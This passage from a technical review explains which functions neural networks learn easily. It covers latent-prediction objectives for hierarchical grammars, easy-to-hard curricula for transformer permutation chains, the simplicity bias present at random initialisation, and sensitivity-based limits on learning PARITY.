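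A different training objective can make the deeper levels much easier to learn. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies networks that predict their own internal descriptions of nearby parts of the input. Once a network has identified the hidden symbols at one level, it predicts those symbols instead of the visible ones, so the next level is no harder than the first. The table shows the estimates for 32 symbols with 8 expansions each, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

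| What the network predicts | Examples needed | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | v × m^L | 131,000 | 537 million |
| Visible symbols | v × m^(L+1) | 1 million | 4.3 billion |
| Its own internal descriptions | v × m³ | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The last row covers all the hidden levels except the class label, which no network can learn without labelled examples. Korchinski and colleagues proved the result for a clustering program, then trained a neural network by gradient descent to do the same task. The number of examples the network needed grew roughly as m^2.9, close to the predicted m^3. The grammar is the same in all three rows, so neither description length nor derivation length can explain the differences between them.

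All these grammars have a fixed tree shape and no ambiguity, which makes them much more regular than natural language. The theory also does not predict which rule a network will learn when the data fit both a tree and a simpler pattern, as in the experiments on English questions.

### Long chains and easy examples

In a tree, the lowest rules are useful before the network has learned the rest, but this may not be true in a chain. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that alternate between information in the prompt and information the network has to store. For example, a prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the network also needs to know that a quarterback plays football.

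The mathematical version has N elements. A permutation is a rearrangement of them, and each chain uses k permutations σ₁ to σₖ, which the prompt supplies, and k hidden permutations π₁ to πₖ, which stay the same in every example. The network starts from an element x and has to find:

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

A transformer can represent the solution with log₂k + 1 layers. Its first layer computes one hidden permutation and the prompt permutation that follows it. Each later layer joins two chains from the layer below, doubling the length. So five layers are enough for k = 16.

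Learning the solution from full-length chains alone is much harder. Suppose there are 5 elements and the learner's version of each hidden permutation is right for 2 of them. With one hidden permutation, the learner is right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each additional step divides this advantage by four, because the prompt's permutations scramble the learner's errors. With 8 steps, the learner beats guessing by only 0.001 percentage points. Measuring this advantage reliably would take billions of examples, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow until nearly all the steps are right.

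Wang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for statistical query learners, which use their data only through averages of limited precision. Gradient descent behaves much like such a learner. If a statistical query learner sees only chains of length k, either the number of examples or the amount of computation it needs grows exponentially with k. But roughly kN log N examples contain enough information for a learner with unlimited computing power to find the hidden permutations, so the difficulty is in reaching the solution.

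The team proved that gradient descent can learn the task if training starts with easier examples, using chains of length 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each stage teaches one layer, and the number of examples needed grows only as a fixed power of k and N. Mixing all these lengths from the start also works. A layer receives no useful signal until the layer below has learned its part, so the network learns the lengths in order even when the examples arrive together.

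The proof uses a simplified transformer in which part of each layer is fixed in advance and each chain length has its own output weights. The team also tested a standard transformer on chains of length 4. It failed when all its training examples had that length, but succeeded when trained on 100,000 examples that mixed lengths 1, 2 and 4.

Yao and colleagues' experiments with chains of facts agree only partly, since training in stages helped but mixing in shorter questions did not. Mixing may help more in theory than in an ordinary network because of the separate output weights, but the standard transformer's success suggests that the kind of task also matters.

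### Simplicity before training starts

Learning signals cannot fully explain a network's bias, because networks already differ in which functions they represent before any training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues gave networks random weights and recorded which functions resulted. Each function assigned yes or no to each of the 128 seven-digit strings of zeros and ones, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The team measured a function's complexity, K, by compressing its list of 128 answers.

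The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function chosen at random is almost certainly complex. In the networks with the strongest bias, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones.

If the bias were weaker, with a function's probability falling only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using much larger initial random weights in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped curve. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they had most of the probability. After training on half of the 128 strings, these networks did much worse on the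 other half than networks with smaller initial weights when the target function was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

The team could predict which functions trained networks would learn by combining the probability that random weights produce each function with how well that function fitted the data. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how many weight settings produce each function, rather than from gradient descent itself.

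Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, agree that the bias exists before training but dispute that all neural networks share it. They measured how rapidly the output of a network with random weights changes across its inputs, and how well that output compresses. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum, nearly always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Normalising the values within each layer and adding connections that skip layers made functions simpler, while multiplying internal values together made them more complex. The number of units per layer had no effect.

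The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mingard and colleagues also found that the bias changes with weight size in tanh networks but hardly at all in ReLU networks, so their "inbuilt" razor is built into certain designs, which are the ones engineers commonly use. Teney and colleagues add that the preferred level of complexity can be too low for some tasks, such as arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and that other designs learn these tasks better.

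Transformers combine features from both lists. They have normalisation and skip connections, but their attention layers multiply internal values. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce simple sequences overall.

Neither study measures whether a network prefers composed rules. A network can compute a compressible function either by composing rules or directly, and two rival generalisations can both be compressible. In the arithmetic task of Zhang and colleagues, a network that treats "d c" like "c d" follows a regular pattern, and so does a network that composes. The bias towards compressible functions explains why networks avoid arbitrary answers to new questions, but not why they would choose the composed answer over another regular one.

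### Functions that depend on every symbol

For transformers, sensitivity gives a more specific account of which functions are hard. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if changed alone. The table compares three functions of strings made up of 101 symbols, each a zero or a one.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs where no single change matters |
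|---|---|---|
| PARITY: is the number of ones even? | 101 | None |
| MAJORITY: are there more ones than zeros? | About 8 | About 84% |
| Report the first symbol | 1 | None |

The proof by Kövér and colleagues applies only to functions for which some single change to the input always alters the output. As the last column shows, these functions include PARITY and the first symbol but not MAJORITY.

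A likely mechanism is attention, which tends to average over many positions when the weights are random. One symbol out of 101 then contributes only about 1% of the average, so changing it rarely changes the answer unless later layers magnify the difference. A network computing MAJORITY needs to detect such a small difference only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal, while one computing PARITY needs to detect it for every string. To report the first symbol, a network must focus its attention on one position. Training may be able to produce that focus, though random weights almost never do.

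A preference for low sensitivity is different from a preference for short derivations, because reporting the first symbol takes a single step. But a preference for low sensitivity can make chained rules harder to learn when every link affects the answer. PARITY can be computed as a chain that switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. The parity of the first 100 symbols does not help predict the parity of all 101, so a partial solution brings no improvement, as in long chains of permutations. Wang and colleagues point out this similarity and cite work in which training on the intermediate parities lets even a one-layer transformer learn the task efficiently.
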